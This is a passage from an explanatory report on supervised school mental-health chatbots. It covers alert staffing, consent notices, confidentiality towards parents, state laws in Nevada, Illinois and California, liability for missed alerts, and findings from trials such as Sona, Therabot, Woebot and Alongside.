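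Pode Falar also promises anonymity and collects no names or addresses. Anonymity may be why some people dare to write, but it means an attendant who fears for a user's life cannot send help unless the user says where they are. Phoning the family would often be unwise too, because about six in ten of the 119 users described their family as a source of pressure. Moreira and Oliveira did not set out to evaluate the service, so whether it prevents suicide attempts remains unknown.

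*AI-Integrated Counseling Administration Quality and Organizational Support* (Novebri, Kurniady and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 619 secondary students in Indonesia, but it describes no chatbot that passes cases to a counsellor and gives no staffing or response times. It links "artificial intelligence" to earlier detection of students at risk, though the AI questions covered online services, class WhatsApp groups and school portals. The strongest link it found was between early detection and general support from the school, such as teachers who help when students bring them a problem. Since the same students answered all the questions at one time, even that link may partly reflect how much they like their school.

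### The dispute over substitution

Brittani Phillips says the chatbot frees her for serious cases. Staff at a middle school in Irving, Texas, gave a similar account of the same product during the 2023–24 school year. Government Technology reported that the school's three counsellors, who served 790 students, had found their workload more manageable over the previous month. Staff had also learned through the app that a distraught student's older sibling had died by suicide, which the principal said the school should already have known.

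Neither account gives the number of hours the chatbot saved, and it may well have added some. In the invented district, staff spend 88 hours a month on alerts. To offset that, the chatbot would have to replace about 350 fifteen-minute counsellor visits a month, or roughly one for every 11 conversations. This could be hard, because many students who confide in a chatbot would never have made an appointment. A district may still accept the extra work because some of it goes to helping students nobody knew about, but it should not plan on saving staff time.

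In EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026), the social worker Sarah Caliboso-Soto points out that software reading text can't hear a student's voice or see her posture. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, an American youth lobbying group, argues that companies measure whether a chatbot eases loneliness now and ignore whether its users end up with more friends. His group would still allow some therapeutic uses. Ava Shropshire, a student who advises Alongside, replies that the app makes asking for help feel normal and can lead students to an adult. A school could check whether it does lead them to one by counting how many chatbot users go on to see a counsellor.

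The claim that chatbots give schools an excuse not to hire counsellors is harder to test. None of these accounts describes a school that dismissed a counsellor because it had bought a chatbot. More likely, a counsellor leaves, the chatbot seems to be enough, and the district never fills the post. Where the law allows the post to stay empty, a district could promise to keep its counselling posts for as long as it uses the chatbot. It could also publish the number of students per counsellor each year, and the share of flagged students who saw a trained person within a week.

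Even with such promises, students in poor districts may get software where students in rich ones get a person. This would be unfair even if the chatbot helped every student who used it. Robbie Torney, who led Common Sense Media's assessment, told Education Week (2026) that school apps can help students but "can't be the only part" of their support. Withholding the chatbot would not give students in poor districts a counsellor, but buying it may make their district slower to hire one. Whether the chatbot's help outweighs that delay depends on the district's budget and on whether parents keep asking for counsellors once the app is available.

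### Whether it is better than nothing

Few students would be without any other support if their school had no chatbot, although people who defend a thinly staffed one often say that it is better than nothing. Students might instead tell a friend or a teacher, text a helpline or write to ChatGPT. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who used chatbots for support had told nobody, so for many students the alternative is a consumer chatbot that no adult at school can see. A supervised service could be an improvement for them, but a student who would otherwise have gone to a teacher she trusts may be worse off.

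At $10 per student, the software costs the hypothetical district $40,000 a year, which could instead pay for a half-time counsellor. Responding to the alerts requires about the same amount of staff time. The counsellor could hold 117 meetings a month, each 45 minutes long, with students who came to her or whom teachers sent. She wouldn't be there at 9 p.m., and she would miss students who can only write about how they feel. A district that can afford the software but not the half-time post to answer its alerts should hire the counsellor instead of buying the software.

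Detecting distress does little good if nobody can respond. Public health agencies generally advise against screening for a condition that nobody can treat, because it causes worry without leading to care. Leaving a student's disclosure unanswered may do more harm, and the Koko trial suggests that many students would not use a crisis line instead. A district that wants to argue for more staff could use an anonymous survey, which would provide similar evidence to alert counts without inviting students to ask for help that is not there.

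Most districts will have some staff time for alerts but not enough, and a less sensitive detector can then help staff reach more students. Suppose staff can handle only 50 alerts a month. At the middle threshold from the earlier example, the system raises 117 alerts, and a random 50 of them would include about 16 of the 40 students who need a human. At the high threshold, it raises 50 alerts, 30 of them for students who need a human. Raising the threshold would help less if staff could dismiss false alerts quickly. The high threshold also still misses ten students, and the district would need more staff to reach them.

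## Consent, confidentiality and legal duties

A school with people to answer alerts still has to explain the service before anyone uses it. A student who writes that she does not want to be alive should already know whether a person will read her message and whether that person may phone her parents.

### What to tell students and parents

Before sending her first message, a student needs to know that she is writing to a machine. She also needs to know who may read her messages, what will lead to a call, how soon someone will respond, and when no one is monitoring the chats. Brittani Phillips's warning that chats are confidential until they can't be is honest, but a student can't tell from it whether cutting herself or skipping meals would end that confidentiality.

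This is a model notice for an invented school with a counsellor on duty every day until 10 p.m.:

> You are writing to a computer program, not a person, and it can get things wrong. Your teachers and parents do not see your chats, but people at the company that makes the program read some of them to check that it works, and a parent may be able to ask the school for a copy. The program alerts our counsellor if you write that you might hurt yourself or someone else, that you have stopped eating, or that somebody is hurting you. She sees the words that set off the alert and a few lines around them, and can open the rest only if she needs it to keep someone safe. She will try to phone you, usually within 15 minutes. She may have to call a parent or another adult, and she will try to tell you first. If somebody is hurting you, the law may make her report it, even if you ask her not to. Someone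 is on duty from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day. At night, nobody at school will see what you write until 7 a.m. The program can miss things, so if you want a person, you can press "Talk to a person" or call 988. If you are in danger now, call 911.

Each sentence in the notice has to be true of the service it describes. The second paragraph would be false at Sonar, where coaches read everything. The response time should come from the school's own log, for example the time within which someone reached nine out of ten students last term, and not from a target the school has never met.

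The notice's line about the night should also appear at the top of the chat whenever nobody is on duty, because a student who read it in September is unlikely to remember it at 2 a.m. in March.

The notice needs to be simple enough for the youngest users to understand. Common Sense Media found that Alongside replies at a seventh-grade reading level whatever the student's age. A nine-year-old might not follow a notice written at that level. A school can test its notice by showing it to ten of its youngest students and asking who would see a message about self-harm, and what would happen if the message were sent at midnight. If two of them get an answer wrong, the school should rewrite that part.

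Parents need the same facts, and should also know that the school will not call them about a breakup, that a call about something serious may leave out some details, and that they may have to stay with their child and lock away medicines that night. They need to know how to refuse the service and how to correct their phone number.

### Why terms of service are not enough

A student who signs up for the chatbot in the same week as a maths app and a library account will probably accept all three sets of terms without opening them. Some Sona users were surprised when a clinician called, which suggests that users may not take in even a separate notice.

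Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* sets a stricter standard, defining consent as a clear, specific, written agreement that the person can withdraw. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count, and neither does closing a pop-up. The definition applies when a licensed professional uses AI to help with recorded or transcribed therapy sessions, so it does not cover every school chatbot. It is still a good test for any school, and a separate consent page with its own button would pass it.

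Consent also requires that people can refuse a service, so telling them about it is not enough. A student cannot really refuse a chatbot if it is the only way to ask for help after school, so the school should offer another route, such as a form that goes straight to the counsellor.

Parents' consent is harder to arrange. A school that requires a signed form will exclude students whose parents forget to return it, and some whose parents don't want the school to hear about life at home. If the school instead enrols every student whose parents don't object, more students can use the chatbot, but some parents will have missed the letter telling them about it. The law may decide whether a parent must consent, since many American states let teenagers consent to some counselling themselves and otherwise require a parent's consent. Where the school has a choice, it could write to every parent, let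 them object, and ask each student to agree at the start of each term.

### Confidentiality towards parents

Most parents expect to be told if their child is at immediate risk of suicide, but students may not tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they think a single message will lead to a call home.

Whether always phoning a parent does more good than letting the counsellor decide depends on how many students it deters from disclosing. Suppose 40 students a month would disclose something serious if the counsellor decided whom to call, and a quarter of them would say nothing if the school always phoned a parent. To do more good overall, the automatic rule would have to help each of the remaining 30 students a third more than the counsellor's judgement would have (40 / 30 = 1.33). That is unlikely, because a sensible counsellor would phone most of the same parents anyway. If only one student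 in 40 said nothing, the automatic rule would need to help the others about 3% more. It might well do so, because it would prevent a tired counsellor from leaving out a parent who ought to know.

An automatic rule gives students especially good reason to stay silent if someone at home is abusing them or would punish them for being gay or transgender.

One option is to decide in advance who hears what:

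| What the student discloses | Who hears about it | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| A breakup or exam stress | Nobody | Nothing |
| Self-harm or skipped meals, with no immediate danger | The counsellor, then usually a parent once she has spoken to the student | The concern and the next appointment |
| Thoughts of suicide | The counsellor and a safe adult at home, the same night | That she is at risk, what to lock away and who will call next |
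| Abuse by someone at home | The counsellor and the child protection service | What the student reported |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity, with no danger | Nobody, unless state law requires it | Nothing |

The third row separates the danger from the reason for it. For example, a girl may be thinking about suicide because she fears that her father will find out about her girlfriend. Her mother needs to know that the girl is at risk and that someone must stay with her tonight, but does not need to know about the girlfriend. If the mother asks why her daughter is so unhappy, the counsellor can truthfully say that the girl may want to explain it herself.

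The student can also have a say. Alongside lets her add a message for the counsellor, who could then ask her which adult to call first and whether anyone at home would make things worse. Her objection alone should not prevent a call, because many students will object simply to avoid trouble. The counsellor can ask what she expects to happen after a call home, because a student who says "Dad would hit me" needs a different decision from one who says "Mum would cry".

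Leaving the decision to a clinician allows for such differences but makes the service less predictable. One counsellor may call home about every mention of self-harm and another only about serious injuries, and a student can't know which of them is on duty. The school can make the service more predictable by setting a default, such as calling a parent whenever a student reports thoughts of suicide. To make an exception, a counsellor would need a colleague's agreement and would write down the reason. This gives abused students some protection while keeping decisions more consistent between counsellors.

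### What students say they would accept

Evidence on what young people will accept is limited. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* (Chan and Tse, 2026) analysed reflections by 69 Hong Kong students aged 13 to 17 who had tried chatbots such as ChatGPT in an online course. The course asked whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Eighteen supported the idea, 28 opposed it, 16 would use one only for minor matters, and seven were unsure or took no position.

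About half of the students would therefore use such a chatbot for something, but their reasons suggest that supervision could put some of them off. They valued anonymity, but a school needs to know who a student is to send help. One student also liked that talking to a chatbot "doesn't bother anyone". A student who already feels like a burden may hold back if she knows her messages could alert a counsellor at 9 p.m. The chatbot could tell her that answering these messages is the counsellor's job.

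The students had volunteered for a study within a course on AI, and nobody asked them about alerts or calls home. *AI as the Therapist* (Chan, 2025) reports similar worries about empathy and trust, but it appears to draw on the same 69 students, so it adds little independent support.

Evidence on how people react to particular responses comes mostly from the Koko trial, where fear of the police was a common reason for avoiding crisis services. Clinicians' views are no better documented. Sarah Caliboso-Soto told EdSurge that her telehealth clinic uses no AI. She said companies often offer the clinic software for taking notes in therapy sessions, and she does not think such software is necessarily bad.

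A school could get better evidence by surveying its own students anonymously. It could tell a random half that the counsellor chooses whom to call and the other half that a parent is always called, then ask whether they would tell the chatbot about thoughts of suicide. Comparing the answers would give an estimate of the share of students who would keep such thoughts from the chatbot because of an automatic call to a parent. The estimate would be better than a guess, although what students say in a survey may differ from what they do.

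### Duties to report and protect

Every American state requires some professionals to report suspected child abuse, and school staff are almost always among them. The duty usually begins with a reasonable suspicion, so a counsellor who reads a boy's message that his uncle touches him can't wait until she is certain it isn't a prank before deciding whether to report it. Software has no such duty, but the vendor's reviewers may, depending on the state and their profession. The contract should therefore specify who files the report and how soon, so that the school and the vendor don't each assume the other has filed it.

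A separate duty concerns danger to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Some states require therapists to act on such threats, while others only permit it. A school should find out which rule applies before a student makes one.

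The best-known American case on schools and student suicide is *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Friends of a 13-year-old had told school counsellors that she was talking about suicide, but she denied it when the counsellors asked her. Maryland's highest court held that counsellors who learn of a student's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which may include warning a parent. Not all courts elsewhere have agreed. A chatbot alert could put a school on notice much as the friends' report did, and the school may still have a duty to act even if the student says they were "just kidding".

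### Who can see the records

The main American law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), generally lets parents inspect the education records of a child under 18. Chats that a vendor stores on a school's behalf may well count as education records, so the model notice says that a parent may be able to ask for a copy. A school that promises complete privacy may have to break that promise if a parent asks to see the chats. Schools can protect students' privacy better by keeping fewer chats and deleting ordinary ones early.

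FERPA also lets a school share information without consent in a health or safety emergency, so it does not stop a counsellor from telling a crisis team what a student wrote. HIPAA, the health privacy law, generally does not apply to records that FERPA covers, though it may apply if a clinic runs the chatbot. Privacy experts told EdSurge that these chats generally lack the legal protection of a conversation with a licensed therapist. A student who has seen a therapist may assume that the chats have the same protection.

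### Where the law allows a supervised chatbot

Lawmakers in American states have taken very different approaches. This is how the rules seemed to apply in October 2026, though a district should ask its own lawyer:

| Place | Can a school's chatbot talk to students about distress? | Can software detect risk and alert a counsellor? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, public schools | No | No, under state guidance |
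| Illinois | Probably only as self-help, not as therapy | Not on behalf of a licensed therapist |
| California | Yes, but it must not try to treat them | Yes, and many chatbots must at least refer users to a crisis service |
| England | Yes, within safety standards and safeguarding rules | Yes, as part of safeguarding |

#### Nevada

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids public schools, including charter schools, from using AI to perform the duties of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker that relate to students' mental health. However, it lets school staff use AI in line with a policy that the state's education department is to write.

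That policy, Wakefield's (2026) memo to school districts, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel*, prohibits staff from using AI to score a student's likelihood of self-harm, judge from her journal whether she is depressed, or generate a response or advice for her. The first two prohibitions rule out the detector. The third rules out the chatbot and probably Sonar's arrangement too, because software drafts the replies even though a coach sends them. Staff may still use AI to schedule, transcribe notes and summarise meetings if a person checks the result.

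Nevada law also bars companies from offering people in the state an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The law does not stop companies from advertising self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care.

Nevada's school rule makes it harder for districts to replace counsellors with software, which is a danger where money is short. However, it also prevents schools from offering a chatbot that would alert a counsellor, while students can still write to ChatGPT at home without any counsellor hearing about it. Whether the rule makes students safer depends on whether Nevada's schools can provide enough counsellors.

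#### Illinois

In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions about treatment, or "detect emotions or mental states". Under the law, therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress in a clinical or professional setting, so the definition covers much of what a support chatbot writes. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

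The law does not apply to self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot that teaches breathing exercises might be exempt, but one that a company sells only to schools may not be "available to the public".

Clinical supervision could weaken a vendor's legal position, because an app with no clinicians can call itself self-help. If a licensed social worker oversees the same app and receives its alerts, the app looks more like therapy, and the social worker may be breaking the law by letting software detect that a student is suicidal. Sonar's coaches would need licences if their texts count as therapy, no matter who drafts the messages. An Illinois district should get a written opinion from the state's licensing department before it buys any of these services.

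#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots" but does not ban them from schools. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A school chatbot with a name and a personality may fit that description, though a vendor could argue that it only teaches skills.

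SB 243 requires operators to have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they have displayed, and the state will publish the data. Operators do not have to report whether anyone used the referrals, so a high count could mean good detection, many false alarms or many users in distress.

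A second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

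GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts chatbots that colleges and universities offer solely for educational use, but it has no matching exemption for schools. If an operator decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, give the child a quick way to connect to the 988 line, or do both. The option to notify a parent does not apply if doing so could put the child in serious danger. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. In the final law, the deadline is "as soon as practicable".

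A company could therefore comply without telling any adult about a child in imminent danger, so a district has to put its own duty to respond in the contract.

Three other provisions affect how a school's chatbot would work:

- The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless it is a regulated medical device, and from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. Asking about suicide should be permissible, since the operator has to judge how serious the danger is.
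- The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next by default, but the law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. A record of last week's alert should qualify.
- Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The limit itself has no exception for a crisis. The school should therefore give students a separate way to exchange messages with the counsellor, which stays open when the chatbot stops.

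According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. The law also removes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Neither set of rules seems to apply during the six months in between.

#### Other states and England

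The rules elsewhere are changing quickly. Utah and New York began regulating chatbots before Nevada did, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Pennsylvania's House Bill 1993, which resembles the Illinois law, would require a client's consent before a therapist used AI even for supporting tasks such as keeping notes (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). American states passed more than two dozen bills on children's safety with social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A district should therefore check the law again each time it renews a contract, and require the vendor to tell it about changes.

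England has no ban like Nevada's. Its Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools, and each school has a designated safeguarding lead who handles concerns about a child. A chatbot's alerts should go to that person or a deputy, so that the school does not run two separate systems.

#### Professional bodies

The two most relevant American associations do not rule out using a supervised chatbot alongside human care. The American Psychological Association advises against relying on chatbots and wellness apps in place of a qualified professional. Under the American School Counselor Association's ethical standards, counsellors should explain the limits of confidentiality to students and act when they foresee serious harm. Both positions are consistent with the model notice above, but a counsellor who follows them is still bound by state law.

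### Who is answerable for a missed alert

No settled rule divides the blame among the school, the vendor and the clinician, and a court might find more than one of them responsible. The likely answer depends on which step failed:

| What went wrong | Who will probably have to answer first | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not flag a plain disclosure | The vendor, and the school if it never tested the product | The message, the risk score and earlier test results |
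| The vendor changed the model or the threshold, and alerts stopped | The vendor | The date of the change and any notice to the school |
| The alert went out and nobody opened it | The school | The duty rota and the time of each call |
| A clinician claimed the alert and did nothing | The clinician and her employer | The time of her claim and what she did next |
| The school had the wrong phone number | The school | The date of the last check |

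A family could be owed nothing for a failure even if everyone involved contributed to it. Many American states give public schools and their staff some immunity from lawsuits. Vendors often limit their liability in the contract, and Common Sense Media points out that mental health apps don't face the malpractice liability that makes therapists careful.

Under Illinois's new law, a therapist who uses AI for a permitted task keeps full responsibility for everything it produces. Wakefield's memo likewise makes licensed professionals in Nevada's schools liable for the accuracy of any AI-generated note or report. These rules give clinicians a reason to check the software's output, but clinicians can't check a disclosure the software never showed them. It would be unfair to blame a counsellor for missing a message when she had no access to it and no say in the alert threshold.

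California places more of the burden on operators. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Both laws define the operator as whoever makes the chatbot available to users, which is normally the vendor but could also be a district that provides the chatbot to its students.

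The contract is the best place to settle these questions before anything goes wrong. It should specify who answers alerts at each hour, who pays if the software fails, how much warning the vendor must give before it changes the model or closes the service, and how long each side keeps the records of an alert. Adam's Law will require operators in California to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after they notify a parent of an imminent danger, or after they learn that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. Districts outside California may have to ask for the same term, because if the vendor deletes the conversation, the family, the counsellor and the court cannot find out what the software missed.

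## What trials and deployments have found

Only trials and the records of working services can show whether the response to an alert reaches the person in danger and whether it helps. Most published studies test a single step of escalation, usually detection. The study of Sona by Glasner and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole process, because it followed alerts from detection to a clinician's assessment and, in a few cases, a safety plan.

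### Sona: the whole chain with adults

The study had two phases with different participants, all American adults who agreed to use Sona, a chatbot for general wellbeing. They first filled in the PHQ-9, and any answer above 0 on item 9, about death or self-harm, raised an alert. In phase 2, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of danger. The researchers limited phase 2 to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety because they wanted enough disclosures to test.

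Alerts appeared in a shared Slack channel. The first clinician to respond marked the alert with an eyes emoji to show colleagues that someone had taken it, then phoned the participant. Participants who answered could go through the ASQ screening questions with the clinician.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
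| People a clinician reached | 25 | 73 |
| People who completed the ASQ | 22 | 53 |
| People in immediate danger, by the ASQ | 0 | 1 |
| People who made a safety plan | Not given | 15 |

The researchers recorded no failed deliveries among the 81 alerts in phase 1 or the 284 in phase 2. In phase 1, clinicians began trying to reach the person after an average of 11.2 minutes (median 5.4, maximum 54). In phase 2, the average was 11.5 minutes and the median 7, but the researchers could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

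These times partly reflect the study's schedule, because participants could fill in the questionnaire only while clinicians were on duty. That meant weekday business hours in phase 1 and any hour from Monday to Friday in phase 2. Alerts from conversations could come at any time, and 8 of the 50 came at the weekend. The paper gives no separate response time for those eight. A school's alerts would come from conversations, so a school without weekend staff would probably not match these averages.

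Escalation mostly failed because clinicians could not reach the people who had triggered alerts. They reached 31% of these people in phase 1 and 42% in phase 2, when they could also text. Texting probably helped, but phase 2 had different participants, and some of them triggered several alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them.

In phase 2, 53 people completed 71 ASQ assessments. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive without immediate danger, and one was acute. So 58% found some risk, although the ASQ counts a suicide attempt at any time in the past as a positive result. Clinicians completed 21 assessments after the 50 conversation alerts (42%), but only 50 after the 234 questionnaire alerts (21%). People who have just written about suicide may be more willing to talk than people who have answered a questionnaire, or they may just have their phone in hand.

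Only 15 people made a safety plan, fewer than one in ten of those who triggered an alert. Some of the people clinicians reached did not want a plan, and others probably did not need one. At least 44 of the 73 were already receiving mental health support. Glasner and colleagues suggest that involving such people's existing therapists may be better than involving the emergency services. A call from a stranger could be most useful to the 18 who had no support.

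At Phase 2's rate, 1,000 users would generate roughly 440 alerts in a month, 77 from conversations and the rest from the questionnaires at the start and end. Answering them at 45 minutes each would take 330 hours, or nearly two full-time posts. An ordinary group of users would have fewer symptoms and probably trigger fewer alerts. Even so, a service that can barely answer the alerts from its chats should be cautious about adding a questionnaire for everyone.

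### The one acute case

The person in immediate danger had triggered an alert with the first questionnaire. Clinicians tried phone, email and text, but got no reply. Thirty days later, the person filled in the questionnaire again and triggered another alert. They again didn't pick up the phone, but they answered a text.

The person told the clinician by text that they were thinking of killing themselves and had made concrete plans. They declined the fuller assessment and the safety plan, and their emergency contact did not answer. The clinician asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check, and the service worked with local police, who found the person. The person denied any intent to kill themselves, received information about local services and was not hospitalized. The county service later followed up.

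Persistence and a second way of making contact mattered in this case. If the study had ended after the first week, this person would have counted only as unreached. It is unknown whether they were already in danger at the first alert, or whether the visit prevented a suicide attempt.

Across both phases, one of the 75 people who completed the ASQ was in immediate danger. The true share could plausibly be from almost zero to about 7%. Clinicians never reached 155 people. If the same share of them were in immediate danger, that would be about two people, or 11 at the upper limit. The rate among them may be higher still, since people with a suicide plan have reasons to avoid a clinician.

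### People who kept using the chatbot

Many people who did not answer a clinician kept talking to Sona. In phase 2, 55 of the 99 people who did not answer finished at least one more conversation after the day of their first alert, and 41 were still active a week or more later. Together with the 48 in phase 1, they had 990 further conversations.

Glasner and colleagues recommend studying whether the chatbot could prompt these people or ask the screening questions itself. Continued use may also mean that someone at risk finds software easier to talk to than a person, which would be a concern for a service meant to bring in a person.

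One of the seven people interviewed said the outreach "made me respect the app more", because it showed that someone was monitoring what they told the AI. But all seven had heard from a clinician, and each received $50 for an hour's interview. Nobody interviewed the people who ignored the calls, who could have said whether they were busy, asleep or avoiding the clinician.

### How far the Sona results reach

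On a benchmark of conversations labelled by four clinical experts, the conversation classifier flagged all 58 in which someone was actively thinking about suicide and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 309 with no sign of danger. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 94%. The comparison also left out ambiguous conversations that fell between the two groups, and the 58 did not include conversations with only passive ideation.

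Nobody knows how many real disclosures the classifier missed. Clinicians reread the conversations of participants who had triggered an alert and found no overlooked case of active suicidal thoughts. The paper describes no such review for the 478 phase 2 participants who triggered no alert, and the classifier would have missed any disclosure they made.

Other limits matter more to a school. The participants were adults with a job or health insurance, recruited through websites where people sign up for research, so many may not have been looking for help. They knew beforehand that a worrying answer would bring a call, so some may have hidden their thoughts. The researchers work for a company, Digital Therapeutics, and were assessing a procedure already in use in the product.

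The study's main limitation is that it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the calls made anyone safer. Of the 83 people who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm at the start of phase 2 and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer reported any. Many might have improved without a call, because people often fill in such questionnaires when they feel worse than usual. The study does show that a staffed team can respond to alerts within minutes, and that most people may still not answer the calls.

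Nobody has measured whether a school would be better or worse at making contact. Having parents' phone numbers and seeing most students the next morning might help, but a teenager who fears a call home might also be less likely to answer than an adult living alone.

### Therabot: clinicians read every reply

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on sample therapy dialogues. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got access immediately and the other 104 had to wait eight weeks.

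After four weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The 3.5-point difference is encouraging, but the comparison is weak because people who know they are waiting for treatment get no attention in the meantime and have no reason to expect to feel better yet.

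Olisaeloka and colleagues report that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies during the trial. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it gave medical advice. Because the trial tested Therabot with this supervision, it provides little evidence of how safe the chatbot would be without it.

If each of the 15 safety interventions concerned a different person, about one in seven people with access had one. That is a high rate for a trial that, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Screening people before they start evidently cannot replace monitoring them for danger later. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that use also rose at times such as the middle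 of the night. Schools are least likely to have anyone on duty then.

The 13 corrections were rare by comparison. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in total, so if the chatbot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. At that rate, if the invented district's 4,000 monthly conversations had 20 replies each, about 40 replies a month would need correcting. In a school where staff see only flagged conversations, most of those replies would reach students without staff knowing.

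Reading every conversation takes more staff time than answering alerts. At five minutes each, the district's 4,000 conversations would take about 333 hours a month, or nearly two full-time posts, on top of the 88 hours for alerts. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that a service could keep this up outside a trial, and they suggest having software choose which conversations people read. That saves time but gives up clinicians' ability to notice mistakes no software had flagged, which was the main strength of the Therabot trial.

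### Woebot: a review after the trial

Woebot Health tested its chatbot without anyone approving replies in real time. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative AI version of Woebot or an older, rule-based version for two weeks. The trial excluded anyone who had a plan or intent to kill themselves or had attempted suicide in the past year.

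A classifier checked everything users typed for clear intent to harm themselves or others, or mention of having recently done so. When it found any, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. The classifier flagged messages from at least 17 of the 81 people with the generative version (possibly 20, as the paper's counts are inconsistent) and 13 of the 78 with the older one. That is about one user in five within two weeks, even though the trial had excluded those at highest risk. Some of the flags may have been false. Users had to contact a helpline themselves, so the trial tested referral rather than direct handover to a clinician.

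After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 replies that the AI had written. None gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The four checks did not cover missed signs of danger, so a reply could pass them all without addressing a remark about not wanting to wake up.

When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply broke none of the reviewers' rules, but they still marked it as undesired. It would be a bad answer for a fourteen-year-old, and a counsellor might also want to know about the drinking.

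There were no serious adverse events. But the trial lasted only two weeks and was too small to compare the safety of the two versions, and all the researchers worked for Woebot Health. The company has since withdrawn the app, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*.

### Trials in which almost nobody was in danger

Smaller studies often report that a chatbot's safety procedure worked without trouble, sometimes because few or no serious cases arose. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an alert. A clinician promptly reviewed each alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. The pilot had excluded people at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, so its results don't show how well the calls would have worked.

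*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports on a small pilot of a chatbot that students used alongside group therapy. The software was meant to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for therapists, but it flagged none. The students may have been well, they may have kept quiet because therapists could read their messages, or the detector may not have worked.

Tests with simulated users can be just as uninformative. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* reports 48 sessions with simulated users, some of whom were given severe depression and suicidal thoughts. None of them mentioned the suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot's crisis procedure never started. Experts gave 44 of the sessions the highest possible safety rating. Real teenagers often keep such thoughts to themselves too, so a more useful test would have scored whether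 the chatbot asked about them.

There are more trials of benefit, and their results vary widely. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found a small average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations. At that size, the average chatbot user would do better than about 62% of the comparison group. But the effect in a new setting could range from clear harm to a very large benefit (−0.85 to 1.67). The trials were also varied. In one, ChatGPT answered questions before knee surgery, and another took place in an English-speaking course. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on adolescents.

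### Alongside in five American schools

The best outcome evidence on a supervised chatbot in schools is for Alongside. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) followed students aged 10 to 18 at five public schools in Texas and New Mexico in the first half of 2024. At least 74% of students at each school qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, so these were the kind of schools that chatbots are supposed to help.

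The number of students shrank at every step:

| Step | Students |
|---|---|
| Could use Alongside | 3,419 |
| Signed in | 2,804 |
| Agreed to share their data | 1,356 |
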